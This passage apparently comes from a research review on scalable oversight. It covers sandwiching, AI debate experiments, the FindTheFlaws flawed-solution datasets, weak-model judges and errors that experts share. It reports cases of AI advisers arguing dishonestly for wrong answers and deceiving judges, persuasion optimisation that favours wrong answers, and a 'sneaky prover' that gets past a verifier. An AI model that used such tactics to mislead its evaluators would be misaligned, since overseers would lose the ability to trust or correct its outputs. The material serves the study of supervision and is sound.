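But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy would have been enough to produce the participants' gain. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest scores 57%, as the participants did on their own. If she keeps the answers she knows and otherwise accepts the model's direct answer, which is right 57% of the time, she scores about 76% without checking anything. That is almost exactly what the participants scored with the model's help. The calculation favors the strategy, because it assumes that she can tell which answers she knows and that the model does equally well on the questions she finds hard.

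In general, if she knows a share *q* of the answers and the model is right on a share *m*, following this strategy beats the model by

*q(1 − m)*

With *q* at 43%, the gain is 18 points for a model that is right 57% of the time, but only 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Even the 4-point gain depends on the model being no better on the questions she can answer than on the others. If it has learned everything she knows, the gain is zero. An expert who judges answers only by comparing them with what she already knows will also add less as models improve, though she starts with a higher *q*.

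The explanation does not cover the reading task, where conversation length made no difference. Participants in that task often checked the assistant's claims by asking for a quotation and then looking for it in the story.

In a further experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions on law, medicine and Lojban, subjects that participants were unlikely to know. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions while talking to GPT-3.5, without access to the web, and spent a median of seven minutes on each question. The model's original answer was right on three of the four questions. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answer.

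The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

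Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison.

### One adviser or two

Debate is a method of supervision in which two advisers defend opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The researchers recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of the student debating team, to act as advisers and judges. Advisers could read the whole story, but judges could see only the short verified quotations that advisers showed them.

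Judges who heard two opposed human advisers chose the right answer 84% of the time. Those who heard a single adviser, assigned with equal chance to argue for the right or the wrong answer, chose correctly 74% of the time. Dishonest single advisers deceived their judges in 40% of cases. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer.

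The results were different when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges' accuracy was 80% with one AI adviser and 78% with two, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were more accurate when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Because GPT-4 is a 2023 model, its weakness at arguing for wrong answers gives little reassurance about later models.

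The judges were overconfident too. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of making advisers more persuasive. One method was to generate several arguments and keep the one most likely to convince a judge. With a single adviser, this made judges less accurate, because wrong answers gained more from the added persuasiveness than right ones. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. With two opposed advisers, selecting for winning arguments made judges more accurate. AI judges reached 75.6% accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge that could read the text.

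This is selection for approval, as in RLHF, and its effect depended on whether anyone was there to contradict the adviser. But the judges in both studies lacked access to the text rather than knowledge of a subject. An expert with the full evidence would be in a better position than any of them.

A newer study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people who already had opinions to judge factual claims about COVID-19. It found that AI debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single adviser reduced accuracy most among people who started with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%. It also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

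In the experiments by Michael and Khan and their colleagues, the single adviser was at a disadvantage because it had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A model in ordinary use argues for the answer it rates highest, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any such method of supervision beat a single adviser free to choose its side. They also describe work by Kenton and colleagues (2024) with AI judges, in which debate had no consistent advantage overall. It helped when the stronger model was wrong but lowered accuracy when that model was right.

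### Solutions with known flaws

To compare evaluators, researchers need wrong answers whose faults they already know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with some questions on law. The datasets contain written solutions that experts have confirmed as correct, as well as flawed ones, most of which come with notes on what is wrong.

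For most of the material, an evaluator has to decide whether a solution is flawed and, if so, identify the flaw. Identifying the flaw shows whether a correct rejection was more than luck. A rater who rejects a flawed solution because of an imaginary fault has reached the right verdict, but she may well accept the real fault the next time she sees it.

One of the medical datasets consists of 222 solutions to exam questions, 160 of which contain mistakes that a language model actually made. A single clinician identified the known error in 34% of the flawed solutions, while the best AI model did so in 80%. On the simpler question of whether a solution was flawed, the clinician's F1 score was 0.55 and the best model's was 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an evaluator accepts flawed solutions or rejects correct ones. The clinician did only moderately better than someone who accepted every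 solution, which would have scored 0.44.

These results count against relying on one expert per answer, but they come from one clinician and questions chosen to be difficult. The labels came from several clinicians, and the paper notes that a panel might have done better. On a separate set of surgery questions, a majority vote of three clinicians correctly described 85% of the errors and the best model 82%, a difference within the margin of error. The evaluators in that set judged solutions sentence by sentence, so the two datasets are not directly comparable. An AI model also decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have favoured a particular writing style.

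The hardest programming items were explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Human programmers correctly described the fault in 26% of these, and the best model in 40%. The programmers agreed with each other so little that some items may have no single right answer.

A researcher could give the same flawed solutions to lay people, individual experts and panels, with different time limits, and record who accepted each one and why. The experts would then be subjects of the experiment too. *FindTheFlaws* supplies material for such a study but does not report one. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in its solutions may also differ from those of a model trained to get past evaluators.

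Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, but recent models score so high that a single expert no longer outperforms them on some of this material. The expert role may have to go to a panel, or to people who investigate for much longer than any rater could.

### A weaker model in the lay person's place

Many researchers now use a weaker AI model instead of a lay person as the evaluator. *FindTheFlaws* suggests using Llama 3.3 70B to supervise a more capable model, with the expert labels as the standard.

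Model evaluators are cheap and can judge thousands of answers without tiring. Most importantly, researchers can train another model against them for as long as they like, which would take too many hours with human experts. Experiments like Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of a weak judge and a strong one can test whether training always leads a model to answers that the evaluator misjudges, and how much a better evaluator slows this down.

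Evidence from model evaluators is much less informative about how often human experts would be misled. A strong model is usually better than a weak one at nearly everything, while a chemist and a novelist may reason equally well and differ only in what they know. Model evaluators have no wages or reputation at stake. Two models trained on similar text may also share blind spots that a human expert would not have. Kirchner and colleagues suspected a related problem when a verifier as large as the prover failed to improve over successive rounds.

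It can also be hard to withhold information from a model. Michael and colleagues point out that the stories in their experiment are in the public domain, so GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. A model judge could then answer from memory while appearing to weigh the advisers' arguments.

Stronger judges can do better for more than one reason. In debates studied by Engels and colleagues (2025), more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues note that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. They also cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they can write a correct one. If human experts are similar, they will be worse at checking solutions than their skill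 at solving problems suggests.

### Errors that experts share

Like other studies that treat expert verdicts as the truth, a sandwiching experiment cannot detect the experts' own mistakes.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Experts accept 10 of them, and lay raters accept 40, including the same 10. Researchers who use the experts' verdicts as the gold label will count only 90 wrong answers. They will report a false positive rate of 33% for lay raters (30 of 90) when it is really 40%, and no errors for the experts. Any individual lay rater who correctly rejects one of the 10 answers the experts accepted will be marked wrong. If training on the experts' verdicts removes the 90 answers they reject, the researchers will report that the model makes no errors, although it still gives the 10 wrong answers the experts accept.

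Even careful labels contain mistakes. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every untimed reader had agreed with the official answer. Yet their debaters, who had worked closely with the stories and knew the official answers, thought about 3% of those answers were probably or definitely wrong and another 10% could be argued either way. The researchers therefore estimated that an ideal judge would match the labels only about 92.5% of the time.

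Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing tasks whose answers a machine can check. Experts could then serve as raters, because their judgment wouldn't be needed to establish the correct answers. The programming half of the 2024 experiment would suit this well, with experienced engineers replacing the students. But AI developers least need expert raters for tasks a machine can check, and experts may do worse where no such check exists. Automated tests may also miss much of what matters. METR found that software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed such tests.

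Researchers can also plant errors, as Dong and colleagues did in the AI scores for teaching videos. But they can only plant errors they have thought of, which rules out any that every expert in the field overlooks. A model can search more widely, as the sneaky prover did in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. The same method could search for errors that get past mathematicians, if the problems had answers that did not depend on their judgment.

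Some judgments can later be checked against outcomes. A biopsy can confirm or refute a diagnosis, and Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. Outcomes can reveal a mistake that a whole profession shares, but they take a lot of work to collect. To distinguish a false positive rate of 10% from one of 20% by the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 200 wrong outputs in each group. Even if every idea turned out to be bad, testing 400 of them at 103 hours each, the average in that study, would take more than 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work for one person.

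Outcomes from ordinary work are easier to collect but incomplete, because people rarely follow up what they reject. A company that builds only the designs its engineers approve will learn how many of those designs fail, but not how many bad designs the engineers turned down, which it needs to calculate their false positive rate. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas to researchers at random, so a low score from the reviewers did not stop anyone from trying an idea.
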